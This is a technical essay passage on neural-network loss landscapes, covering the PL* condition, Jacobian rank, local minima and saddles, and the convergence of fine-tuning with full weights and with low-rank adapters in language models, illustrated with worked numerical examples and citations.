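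In a two-layer network with many hidden units, each unit contributes only a little to the output, and training can change the output substantially by moving every weight a tiny amount. No single unit moves far enough for its own curvature to matter. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) describes the outputs of such networks as approximately affine (a constant plus a linear function) in the parameters on each fixed ball. It also notes that the squared loss of a network need not satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality globally.

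In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the required width is proportional to R^(6H + 2), where R is the radius and H is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the bound by about a million. Practitioners don't choose network widths by this formula, and Liu and colleagues call the tool "somewhat crude".

Staying in a region where K hardly changes also has a drawback. According to *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima* (2026), the small steps and special starting points in these proofs are known to limit feature learning, the process by which a network forms new internal representations of its data. A nearly constant K is sufficient for PL* but not necessary. For example, adding a curved function at the output makes K vary however wide the network is, but Liu and colleagues show that PL* still holds if the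 slope of that function stays away from zero.

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so a theorem about random starting points doesn't show whether a language model satisfies PL*, although the condition can hold around any starting point.

### Counting parameters

How common singular points are depends on how many equations the parameters must satisfy for the Jacobian to lose rank. The Jacobian has n rows of m numbers each, and it loses rank when some row is a combination of the other n − 1 rows. Matching all m numbers in that row means satisfying m equations. Adjusting the n − 1 coefficients of the combination can take care of n − 1 of them, so the parameters must happen to satisfy the remaining m − n + 1. Mathematicians call this number the codimension of the singular set. In three-dimensional space, a surface has codimension 1, a curve 2 and an isolated point 3.

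For a single output, the codimension of the singular set is m, the number of parameters, so singular points should be isolated. With a million parameters and 1,000 outputs, the codimension is 999,001, and a random starting point will land on the singular set with probability zero. The more a network's parameters outnumber its outputs, the smaller the singular set should be. Liu and colleagues claim on this basis that PL* holds over most, but not all, of an overparameterized network's parameter space.

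The count is what to expect from systems without special structure, but neural networks have a good deal of structure. In the miniature network, m = 3 and n = 2, so the count predicts a singular set of codimension 2, which is a curve. The actual singular set is the entire plane c = 0, because both outputs are multiplied by c and setting it to zero makes two columns of the Jacobian zero. A random start still has probability zero of landing on the plane, but the plane, unlike a curve, divides the space in two, so a training path is much more likely to have to cross it.

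Spare parameters also tend to keep the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a Jacobian of independent random numbers, citing a bound on the average logarithm of K's condition number, here the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For 1,000 outputs, the bound is about 17.4 with 1,001 parameters and 6.4 with 2,000, which correspond to ratios of tens of millions and several hundred. The entries of a real network's Jacobian are not independent random numbers, so this is at best a rough guide.

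The condition always fails when there are fewer parameters than outputs. K is an n × n matrix with rank at most m, so if m is less than n, K has a zero eigenvalue at every point, and at every point there are targets for which PL* does not hold. The landscape can still be free of traps. Suppose a model has one parameter w and both its outputs equal w, while the targets are 0 and 1. The loss is lowest at w = ½, where it equals ¼. The gradient is zero there but the loss is not, which violates PL*, even though the landscape is a parabola. The original inequality, which subtracts the lowest attainable loss, still holds.

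Having more parameters than outputs is therefore necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima* explains that in much of the theory, "overparametrised" means that the tangent kernel has full rank, which is a stronger condition than having more parameters than outputs. According to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), some bad minima remain even when the network is made wider. The number of parameters a proof needs also depends on the method. For networks with one hidden layer, the best earlier results required the number of parameters to grow with the square of the number of training examples. Eftekhari and colleagues used a weighted form of gradient descent to reduce this to growth in proportion to the number of examples.

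Large language models may not have more parameters than equations to satisfy. Liu and colleagues note that models with billions or trillions of parameters often train on comparably large datasets, and that a model with many outputs per example has more equations to satisfy. For such cases, they propose a relaxed condition that requires the PL* inequality to hold only where the loss is at least some value ε. Below ε, the landscape may have any shape, including local minima. If the condition holds in a large enough ball, gradient descent reaches a loss below ε exponentially fast. This is often enough in practice, because developers usually stop training early. Liu and colleagues conjecture that many large models satisfy the relaxed condition along their training path, but they don't prove it.

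### Full rank without a lower bound

Full rank at every point does not give PL*, because the smallest eigenvalue can be positive everywhere and still come arbitrarily close to zero. Take a model with one parameter and one output,

F(w) = arctan(w)

and a target of 2. The derivative is 1/(1 + w²), which is never zero, so the Jacobian has full rank everywhere and the loss has no critical points. But arctan(w) always stays below π/2, about 1.571, so the model can never output 2. Gradient descent pushes w towards infinity while the loss approaches 0.092, a value that it never quite reaches.

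The tangent kernel here is 1/(1 + w²)², which falls from 1 at w = 0 to about 0.0001 at w = 10 and about 0.00000001 at w = 100. Progress slows as the kernel shrinks, so with a step size of 0.1, a run from w = 0 takes about 6,000 steps to reach w = 10 and about 7.5 million to reach w = 100.

In the terms of the control theorem, this model fails global controllability, since no parameter value produces the target. The loss does at least approach the lowest value available. A second parameter removes that consolation:

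F(w, v) = arctan(w) + v³

Every target is now reachable, because v³ can take any value. The Jacobian still has full rank everywhere, since the derivative with respect to w is never zero. Both parameters are also free, so all three conditions of the control theorem hold, and the loss has no critical points except exact fits.

Yet gradient descent with small steps fails from every start at which v is zero or negative. The slope in the v direction is proportional to v², so v rises towards zero but never passes it. Meanwhile w goes to infinity and the loss again approaches 0.092, although some parameters give zero loss, such as w = 0 and v = 1.26. The landscape has no trap, but training still approaches a loss higher than the minimum. Russell and colleagues had to leave this kind of case open when they noted that convergence requires additional conditions. One such condition is a uniform lower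 bound on the eigenvalue over a large enough region.

Real networks can behave like this. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) studies fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, including one used in GPT-3, under continuous gradient descent. It proves that the parameters either converge to a critical point or grow without limit while the loss approaches an "asymptotic critical value", a level at which the landscape flattens out at infinity. The limit of 0.092 in the arctan example is one such value.

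Kranz and colleagues also proved that a network's parameters can diverge to infinity even when training succeeds. If the target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and dataset are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite parameters make it exactly zero. In any run that starts with a loss close enough to zero, the loss then converges to zero while the parameters diverge. In their experiments, which included recognizing handwritten digits, the parameters kept growing as the loss fell.

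### Cross-entropy loss

Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) given earlier, and its minimum also lies at infinity. With two possible answers, the loss on one example is

ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z))

where z is the lead that the network's score for the correct answer has over the other. The loss is zero only if the correct answer has probability exactly 1, which requires an infinite z. As Belkin points out, any successful optimization must eventually leave every ball of fixed radius, so a theorem that guarantees an exact solution inside a ball cannot apply.

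The loss also no longer falls exponentially. Suppose training could adjust z directly, so that the tangent kernel is exactly 1. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the loss takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 0.01 and about 10,000 to fall to 0.001. With squared error and the same kernel and step size, every tenfold reduction takes 11 steps.

The reason is that the slope of ℓ shrinks along with the loss. Once ℓ is small, its slope is about −ℓ, so half the squared slope is about ½ℓ², and the PL* inequality holds only while ℓ is above roughly 2μ. This is an instance of the relaxed condition, since for any loss level ε above zero, the inequality holds down to ε with some positive μ, and a lower ε needs a smaller μ.

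The argument against traps holds up better here than the guarantee of speed. As a function of the scores, cross-entropy has no local minima apart from the best value. With definite correct answers, its slope is also never zero, so the loss has no critical points if the Jacobian has full rank. This does not prove that training reaches the best value, because the second arctan example had no critical points either. Kranz and colleagues partly fill this gap. They prove that for each network and dataset in the class they study, there is a threshold such that any run that gets within that distance of the lowest loss goes on to approach the lowest loss. They do not calculate how large the threshold is.

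Squared error would avoid the problem, and Belkin cites experiments in which it slightly outperformed cross-entropy on most of the classification tasks tested, including language tasks.

### Where the translation is loose

The chain rule and the rank argument are the same in both fields. The differences come from how people train networks and what they want the networks to do.

One difference is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to keep them from growing without bound. Kranz and colleagues note that such a penalty guarantees a global minimum. But it also makes the loss depend directly on the parameters, not only on the outputs. The corresponding term in control theory is a running cost, such as the energy a laser pulse uses, which Russell and colleagues excluded from their theorem. With a penalty, the gradient can vanish even at full rank, because the pull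 towards smaller parameters can balance the pull towards the targets.

For example, the function F(w) = tanh(10(w − 3)) + 0.01w always increases, so its Jacobian has full rank everywhere. With a target of 1, the squared-error loss has a single minimum, an exact fit near w = 3.2. Adding the penalty 0.05w² creates a trap near w = 0.2. The total loss there is about 2.0, compared with about 0.5 at the best setting, near w = 3.1.

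The requirement of unrestricted controls also needs care when parameters are frozen or rescaled. Freezing some of a network's parameters removes columns from the Jacobian, which can lower its rank but never raise it. Rescaling parameters changes the kernel without changing what the network can compute. If a developer replaces w by 0.1 × s and trains s, the kernel becomes 100 times smaller, and so does the rate that PL* guarantees at a given step size. A larger step makes up for this if all parameters are scaled by the same factor, but if only some are rescaled, the condition number can get worse, so that no single step size works well in every direction.

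The translation from control to learning is loosest for the final state, which in the control problem is everything the experimenter wants to steer. In learning, F(w) lists only the network's outputs on the training examples, while developers care about a much larger set of inputs. Each additional prompt adds rows to the Jacobian, but its rank can never exceed m. A finite network can therefore be fully controllable on a limited list of prompts but never on all possible prompts at once. Zero training loss fixes the outputs on the training examples, and the model's behaviour on other inputs depends on which of the many exact fits training reaches.

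## Where the rank condition fails in neural networks

Multiplying two parameters is enough to produce a singular point. A model with parameters u and v, output f = uv and target 1 has squared-error loss ½(uv − 1)². Its Jacobian is (v, u), which loses rank only at the origin, where the gradient vanishes and the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle because raising both parameters to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.49, while moving them 0.1 in opposite directions raises it to about 0.51.

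If the parameters are tied so that v = −u, the output becomes −u², and the loss ½(1 + u²)² has its minimum of ½ at u = 0. The tie removes every direction that led downhill from the origin. Because −u² is never positive, this is the global minimum of the tied model, so the origin is a trap only by comparison with the untied model.

A slightly different tie, v = u² − u, produces a full trap. The output is u³ − u², which reaches the target at about u = 1.47. But near u = 0 the output is still roughly −u², so u = 0 remains a local minimum, with loss ½. Gradient descent with small steps converges to u = 0 from any starting point below u = ⅔.

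### Tied weights in a transformer

Large language models often use the same weights to turn input symbols into vectors and to turn the final vectors into scores for the next symbol. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi et al., 2024) showed that sharing weights this way can create a trap in a one-layer transformer. The data were sequences of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A 0 is followed by a 1 with probability p, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability q.

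If p + q is greater than 1 and the weights are tied, the landscape has a bad local minimum at which the model ignores the current symbol and predicts the overall frequency of ones, p/(p + q). In experiments with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the tied model converged to this minimum. After a 0, it predicted a 1 with probability of about 0.38 instead of 0.5. Its loss there is about 0.67, compared with 0.62 at the best setting. The untied model and deeper models learned the right probabilities.

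The cause is probably a sign restriction, as in the tie v = −u. When p + q exceeds 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0. But on the direct path from input to output, tied weights multiply a vector by itself. The result is never negative, so this path cannot make a repeated 1 less likely. Other layers can reverse the effect, which is why a perfect setting exists. Whether a training run reaches it depends partly on where the run starts, which *Local to Global* (2024) examines for the same model.

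### Zero weights and depth

Adding a third factor, f = uvw, leaves the origin a saddle but puts a plateau around it. The loss has no curvature at the origin in any direction, although increasing all three parameters together still lowers it. If every parameter starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the parameters reach 0.5 after about 43 steps with two factors and about 985 with three.

Weight decay can turn this plateau into a trap. A penalty of 0.05(u² + v² + w²) curves upwards in every direction, and near the origin the product is too flat to cancel this curvature. The origin becomes a local minimum with loss 0.5, while the total loss at u = v = w = 1 is 0.15. With two factors, the same penalty leaves the origin a saddle, because the product's downward curvature is stronger than the penalty's upward curvature. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*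 (2025) proves more generally that penalized products of matrices have no traps with two layers but do with three or more.

### Inactive, duplicated and saturated units

A ReLU unit, common in neural networks, outputs max(0, z) for input z. If z is negative on every training example, the unit outputs zero on all of them and small changes to its weights have no effect. The simplest example is the loss (1 − ReLU(w))². Every negative w is a true trap, because the loss there is 1 and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves, although w = 1 would fit perfectly. In a larger network an inactive unit only adds columns of zeros to the Jacobian, which does no harm if other units can still move the outputs in the required directions.

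Two hidden units with the same input weights also reduce the rank, because changing the output weight of one has exactly the same effect as changing that of the other. If a smaller network is at a critical point and one of its units, with output weight a, is split into two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a, the network computes the same function for every γ. Every γ also gives a critical point, so the larger network has a line of them.

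Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues examined these lines in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) and found mostly saddles, though some lines contain stretches of local minima. In very small networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), 10% to 30% of runs converged to such a stretch. Adding biases removed almost all of them.

Some loss landscapes also contain "channels to infinity", along which the input weights of two units become equal while their output weights grow without bound, one positive and one negative. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training appears to have settled in a flat minimum. In experiments, training from ordinary random starts often entered these channels, especially when the target function was rough. The final losses were about as good as those at ordinary minima.

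Saturation mostly causes plateaus, not traps. A softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the correct one is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is again its lead in score, and the slope of p is p(1 − p). At z = −10, the model is almost certain of the wrong answer and the slope is about 0.00005. The slope is positive at every finite z, so no finite score is a trap.

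How much this matters depends on the loss. Suppose training adjusts z directly, with a step size of 0.1. Under squared error on the probability, getting from z = −10 to z = 0 takes about 220,000 steps. Under cross-entropy it takes about 110, because the slope of the logarithm cancels the small factor p. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this plateau because it uses cross-entropy, but policy gradients in reinforcement learning can encounter it.

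A softmax also has an exact loss of rank, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This loss is harmless because the missing direction would change the sum of the probabilities, which has to be 1.

### Traps that width does not remove

In a common test, one network (the teacher) generates the targets and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. A perfect solution exists if the student is at least as wide as the teacher. For students and teachers with two ReLU units each, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves there are no traps as long as both student units have nonzero weights and the angle between the teacher's weight vectors is at most 90 degrees.

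Slightly larger networks do have traps. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with 6 to 20 units, normally distributed inputs and a teacher whose weight vectors are at right angles. They ran gradient descent until it stalled above zero loss, then verified by computer that a local minimum lay a tiny distance from where it stopped. The traps were also easy to hit, and in 1,000 runs at each size, the share that ended in one tended to increase with network size.

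Safran and Shamir found that traps were much rarer when the student had one more unit than the teacher, and they found none when it had two or more extra units. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* reports the same change for a teacher with 17 units. When the student and teacher are equally wide, final losses cluster at a few distinct levels, each belonging to a family of traps. When the student has two extra units, nearly all runs end with a loss close to zero.

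These results suggest that enough width would remove every trap, and a classical theorem seemed to prove it for networks with one hidden layer and at least as many units as training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that the theorem is false. They proved three results of their own:

- For smooth activation functions, fully connected networks of any depth and width can have traps, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. The inputs can be almost any set of at least three examples, but with d input features there must be more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples, and the targets have to be specially chosen.
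- For activation functions with a straight segment, such as ReLU, almost any inputs and targets will do if every hidden layer is wider than the input and there are more than d + 1 examples. The network must also be able to fit the data, since otherwise the minimum might be the best one available.
- For sigmoid networks with one input, one hidden layer and at least as many units as examples, the targets that produce a trap are not infinitely rare. They fill a region of positive volume.

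In a ReLU network, some choices of weights keep each unit on one linear piece across all examples. The network then computes a linear function on the data, and it still does after any small change to the weights. If that function is the best linear fit, no small change can lower the loss, even though a larger one could make the function nonlinear and fit the data. For smooth activations, Ding and colleagues chose weights and targets such that small changes can move the outputs only sideways or away from the targets. Transversality fails at those weights, however many parameters the network has.

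### How bad are these traps?

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves a result that at first seems to contradict this. If a two-layer network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, its landscape has no spurious valleys, meaning that from every starting point some continuous path leads to a global minimum without going uphill.

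Both results are correct, because a path along which the loss never increases may begin with a flat stretch. The loss (1 − ReLU(w))² has such a path, which starts at w = −1, stays level until w = 0, and then descends. Gradient descent doesn't follow it because the gradient is zero on the flat stretch. Width can therefore guarantee a way out of every trap without guaranteeing that training will find it. Random noise in the updates might help on a flat stretch, but only if the noise doesn't vanish there too.

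Venturi and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid and similar activations at any width, some data distribution produces arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. A random start has a positive probability of landing in one, and the loss has to rise before training can leave it. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, which requires a finite dataset whose number of examples doesn't exceed the network's width. The bad distributions are also worst cases constructed for the proof. For more typical data and ReLU-type units, they showed that a random start very probably has a descending path to within roughly 1/p of the lowest possible loss, where p is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves that gap.

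### Removing every trap with one extra neuron

Another line of work removed all traps by changing the network slightly. In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) added a single unit with output a·exp(w·x + b) to a binary classifier, and a penalty on a² to its loss. They proved that every local minimum of the new loss is a global minimum, and that the added unit outputs zero there. The result holds for almost any network design, provided the original network can classify the training data correctly and the loss is of a particular smooth type. In *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2019) extended the theorem to networks with several outputs and to common losses such as cross-entropy and squared error.

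If one neuron were really enough, training would never have been difficult. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, made the mechanism visible by dropping the neuron altogether. For any loss L(θ) whose lowest value is zero, they defined

L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ) · (1 + (a·eᵇ − 1)²) + λa²

with λ > 0. At a critical point, the slopes in the a and b directions must both vanish:

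2L(a·eᵇ − 1)eᵇ + 2λa = 0

2L(a·eᵇ − 1)a·eᵇ = 0

Multiplying the first equation by a and subtracting the second leaves 2λa² = 0, so a = 0. The first equation then reduces to −2L·eᵇ = 0, which requires L = 0. Every critical point of the new loss is therefore a perfect fit.

Applied to the tie v = u² − u, which has a trap at u = 0 with L = ½, this construction gives a landscape with no trap. But the new factor multiplies the slope in the u direction by a positive number, so it never reverses that slope, and a run that starts at u = 0 stays there. Meanwhile, a shrinks towards zero and b grows without limit, keeping a·eᵇ close to 1, and the new loss approaches ½. The run ends with the same useless model as before, but the minimum now lies at infinity, so it no longer counts as a local minimum. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave it to the reader to judge whether removing minima like this is "trivial,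 deep, or both".

Kawaguchi and Kaelbling had described this failure themselves. Training on their modified loss can send the added parameters to infinity instead of finding a global minimum, though a developer can detect this by monitoring the size of those parameters. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes the stricter goal that a landscape have neither bad local minima nor descending paths to infinity. Weight decay can stop the parameters from going to infinity, but it may create new traps.

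### Starting from a pretrained model

For fine-tuning, a trap matters only if it lies where a run from the pretrained weights is likely to go.

The most relevant recent theorem, from *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026), covers transformers with many layers, attention and normalization, trained with squared error. If the last feedforward block has more than N·d hidden units, where N is the number of examples and d the dimension of each output, then the Jacobian has full rank except on a set of parameters with probability zero. Outside that set, every critical point is a global minimum. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with a suitable step size brings the gradient down to a chosen tolerance.

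This still allows traps, because all of them may lie in the exceptional set. In the example with v = u³ − u², the Jacobian is zero only at u = 0 and u = ⅔. A run from u = 0.5 has full rank at every step but still converges to the trap at zero. Wang's width condition is also hard to meet. For 1,000 examples and d = 4,000, it requires more than four million hidden units, but such a block is usually only about three or four times as wide as d.

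Wang's argument probably extends to pretrained starting points. Pretraining begins at random weights, and an ordinary gradient step does not move a large set of starting points into a set of probability zero. A pretrained model should therefore not be exactly at a singular point. It may still be close to one, with a smallest eigenvalue so low that training is slow. Pretraining might also have moved the weights into a channel to infinity.

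Other work on transformers is encouraging but covers much simpler models. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) shows that one-layer transformers recover a broad class of teacher models, with a loss that falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) rules out bad critical points for one classification task, but only in terms of simplified parameters, and cautions that the result does not automatically carry over to the actual attention weights. In the model f = uv, for example, the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of f but has a saddle as a function of u and v.

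Attention can also have real traps. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies a task in which the model must find the one relevant position in a sequence and read a value from it. Its numerical experiments found a second, worse minimum, where the model confuses the feature that marks the position with the feature that carries the value. The experiments reached this minimum by starting from a point where the two features were already mixed up. A pretrained model that has learned to tell such features apart would presumably start closer to the good minimum, while one that has learned a misleading association could start where training leads to the worse one.

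## Does language-model fine-tuning meet the conditions?

Simple arithmetic shows that ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model fails the strict rank condition. Suppose a developer trains all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, where a token is a word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 128,000. At every position in every answer, the model outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number of scores is

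1,000 × 200 × 128,000 = 25.6 billion

The Jacobian has 25.6 billion rows and only 8 billion columns, so its rank is at least 17.6 billion short of full row rank at every setting of the weights. The softmax makes one direction irrelevant at each position, but these 200,000 directions account for only a tiny part of the shortfall.

The network's design lowers the rank further. Models of this size typically compute the scores at each position by multiplying about 4,096 numbers by the same output matrix. The whole table of scores is then the product of a 200,000 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 128,000 matrix, and small changes to these matrices can move it in at most about 1.33 billion independent directions.

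### Only the target tokens have to move

Supervised fine-tuning does not need control over all these scores. Its loss depends only on the probability of the correct token at each position, which makes 200,000 probabilities. Write pᵢ for the i-th of them and n for 200,000. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1/n) · (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₙ)

If the gradients in the bracket are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, their sum cannot be zero. Some small change to the weights then raises every target probability at once. Transversality therefore holds, even though fine-tuning falls billions of directions short of full controllability.

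Independence is plausible because there are 40,000 parameters for each target token. By the equation count used earlier for overparameterized networks, independence would fail only if the weights satisfied almost 8 billion equations, though the special structure of networks can make that count misleading.

The developer gives up control over how the remaining probability is divided among the other 127,999 tokens at each position. This doesn't matter when training on written answers, but it would matter for distillation, which trains one model to copy another's probabilities across the whole vocabulary and so sets a target for all 25.6 billion scores.

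Contradictory data do not violate transversality either. If the same prompt appears with two different answers, the gradients of the two competing tokens cancel once each has half the probability, but that split already gives the lowest possible loss at that position.

Similar prompts that need opposite answers are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one differ by a single word, and the model's tendency to refuse is a for the harmful request and a + 0.1b for the harmless one, where a and b are parameters. To raise both tendencies by 1, a must increase by 1. To raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, b must also fall by 20. The tangent kernel has full rank, but its eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.005. Under gradient descent on squared error, the model therefore learns to tell the two requests apart about 400 times more slowly than it learns to refuse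 both.

### How nearly linear is fine-tuning?

A landscape can also be free of traps for a reason that has nothing to do with rank. Suppose the weights θ stay so close to their pretrained values θ₀ that a linear approximation describes the outputs:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

Cross-entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the scores. If the scores are linear in the weights, the loss is also convex in the weights, so it has no traps, whatever the rank of the Jacobian J. Researchers call this linear case the linearized or kernel regime, because the tangent kernel stays constant in it.

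Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a review, the model might complete "This is ___", and the researchers compared its scores for "great" and "terrible".

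The researchers counted a run as showing kernel behaviour if it passed three tests. A classifier built from the fixed kernel had to reach 90% of the performance of real fine-tuning, the linearized model had to achieve at least half of the improvement from real fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay roughly the same. The fixed kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 consistently passed all three tests. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and half of the improvement is a lenient standard for a good approximation.

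In some cases, the fixed kernel scored far below fine-tuning. With 16 examples per label, it scored 56.0% on TREC, a task of classifying questions by type, where fine-tuning scored 80.3%. The gap was much smaller on SST-2, a sentiment task, where the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. Three tasks about whether one sentence follows from or answers another (MNLI, SNLI and QNLI) also did not consistently show kernel behaviour, nor did MPQA, where inputs are often only one or two words.

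Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain why linearization fails on some tasks. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. Their theory, which assumes a very wide network, predicts linear behaviour when the prompt turns the task into something the pretrained model can nearly do already, so that the weights hardly need to move. If the theory is right, linearization should describe small adjustments better than it describes the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

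Another approach is to force the weights to stay close. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. For squared error, they proved that after training time t the weights have moved at most

C · (1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

where C depends on the initial error and on how fast the outputs can change. Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to t. With it, the limit never exceeds C/λ. They also bounded the difference between the outputs of the real and the linearized model, but that bound keeps growing with t, so it is useful only for limited training.

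Their experiments used RoBERTa-base with cross-entropy and low-rank adapters. The results on SST-2 included these:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between real and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalty cut the distance by almost 90% but the gap by only about 40%, and light penalties made the gap larger than it was with no penalty. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, the strongest penalty reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.06 and accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. The title therefore overstates the evidence. A strong enough penalty does pull fine-tuning towards the linearized model, but a substantial difference remains even when the weights barely move.

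Post-training on the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro's probably moves a model much further from its starting weights than fine-tuning on these small classification tasks does. For such training, linearization is at best a rough approximation of the landscape.

### Adapters limit the controls

Many developers do not train all the weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps a pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

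W = W₀ + UVᵀ

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then U is m × r and V is n × r, where r is the rank of the adapter. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 parameters. That is fewer than the 200,000 target tokens in the example above, so the tokens' gradients cannot all be independent if only one matrix is adapted. Transversality may still hold, because it only requires the sum of the gradients to be nonzero. Adapters on 64 such matrices have about 4.2 million parameters, or 21 per target token.

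In the language of control theory, an adapter restricts the controls, and such restrictions can create traps. Take an update T with two rows and two columns, and the loss

L(T) = ½(t₁₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂₂ − 0.9)² + t₁₂² + t₂₁²

If all four entries can vary freely, this loss is a bowl with its lowest point at t₁₁ = 1, t₂₂ = 0.9 and zeros elsewhere. A rank-one adapter cannot produce that matrix. Its lowest possible loss is 0.405, at t₁₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. But t₂₂ = 0.9 with zeros elsewhere is also a local minimum of the rank-one problem, with a loss of 0.5, so it is a trap.

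A rank-two adapter turns this trap into a saddle. Its second component can raise t₁₁ from 0 to 0.01 without changing the other entries, which lowers the loss to 0.490. If the last two terms were ½t₁₂² and ½t₂₁², every entry would have the same curvature and the point would be a saddle at rank one too. Most of the theorems about adapters rely on extra rank, even curvature or both.

As in the model f = uv, the gradient vanishes when both factors are zero, so training normally starts with one factor random and the other zero. This makes the initial update zero but usually leaves the gradient nonzero. The factors are also not unique, since multiplying U by an invertible r × r matrix and adjusting V to match leaves the product unchanged.

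In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) study which changes to the product affect the network's outputs on the training data. They linearize the network around the pretrained weights and find that this depends on the inputs to the adapted layer and on how strongly the network's output responds to that layer. In one of their examples, the outputs on the training data depend only on two products, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, with targets of 1 and 0. The exact fits form two families, one with a₂ = 0 and the other with b₂ = 0. The Jacobian loses rank where the families cross, but the loss is already zero there, so the crossing is not a trap. Training can still slow down near the crossing, because the slope of the squared error in a₂b₂ shrinks faster there than it would for a single parameter.

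Their experiments on transformers and simpler networks showed that this geometry varies strongly from layer to layer, and that a layer can have undetectable directions without any of them mattering for the adapter.

### A rank threshold for the linearized model

An adapter can make the landscape non-convex even if the network is perfectly linear in its weights, because the update is a product of two trained factors. Malladi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by in effect leaving one factor, which is random, untrained. They showed that at the start of training the adapter's kernel approximates the kernel of full fine-tuning, because the random factor acts as a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. Each halving of the permitted error requires four times the rank.

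Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima*, kept the product and let both factors train. Let r be the rank of the adapter, K the number of output scores per training example and N the number of examples. They proved that the linearized loss has no traps if

r(r + 1)/2 > KN

The theorem also requires a convex loss function, the existence of a best solution, and a small random penalty added to the loss. The penalty can be arbitrarily small, but practical training doesn't include one, so the result only suggests that traps are unusual in practice.

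For KN = 1,000, rank 44 gives 990 and rank 45 gives 1,035, so the theorem requires a rank of at least 45. The required rank grows roughly as the square root of 2KN.

The proof works by counting the conditions that a critical point must satisfy. At such a point, a symmetric matrix built from the gradient and the penalties must multiply every column of the stacked factors U and V to zero. If the r columns are independent, this imposes r(r + 1)/2 conditions on the matrix. But the gradient depends on only KN numbers, one for each output score. If there are more conditions than numbers, a random penalty almost surely makes the conditions impossible to satisfy. The columns must then be dependent, so the adapter has a spare component. In the 2 × 2 example, a spare component opened a way down from the trap. When the loss is convex, a spare component opens a way down from every critical point that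 is not a global minimum.

The theorem covers every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature, so it also rules out second-order traps of the kind Pechen and Tannor found in the three-level atom.

Jang and colleagues tested the theorem on a linearized RoBERTa-base with two labels and 32 examples, so KN = 64 and the theorem requires a rank of at least 11. On six language tasks, training converged to the same loss at different ranks, but more slowly at lower ranks. They suspect that low ranks create plateaus or saddles. Because the model was linearized, these runs don't test whether real fine-tuning satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

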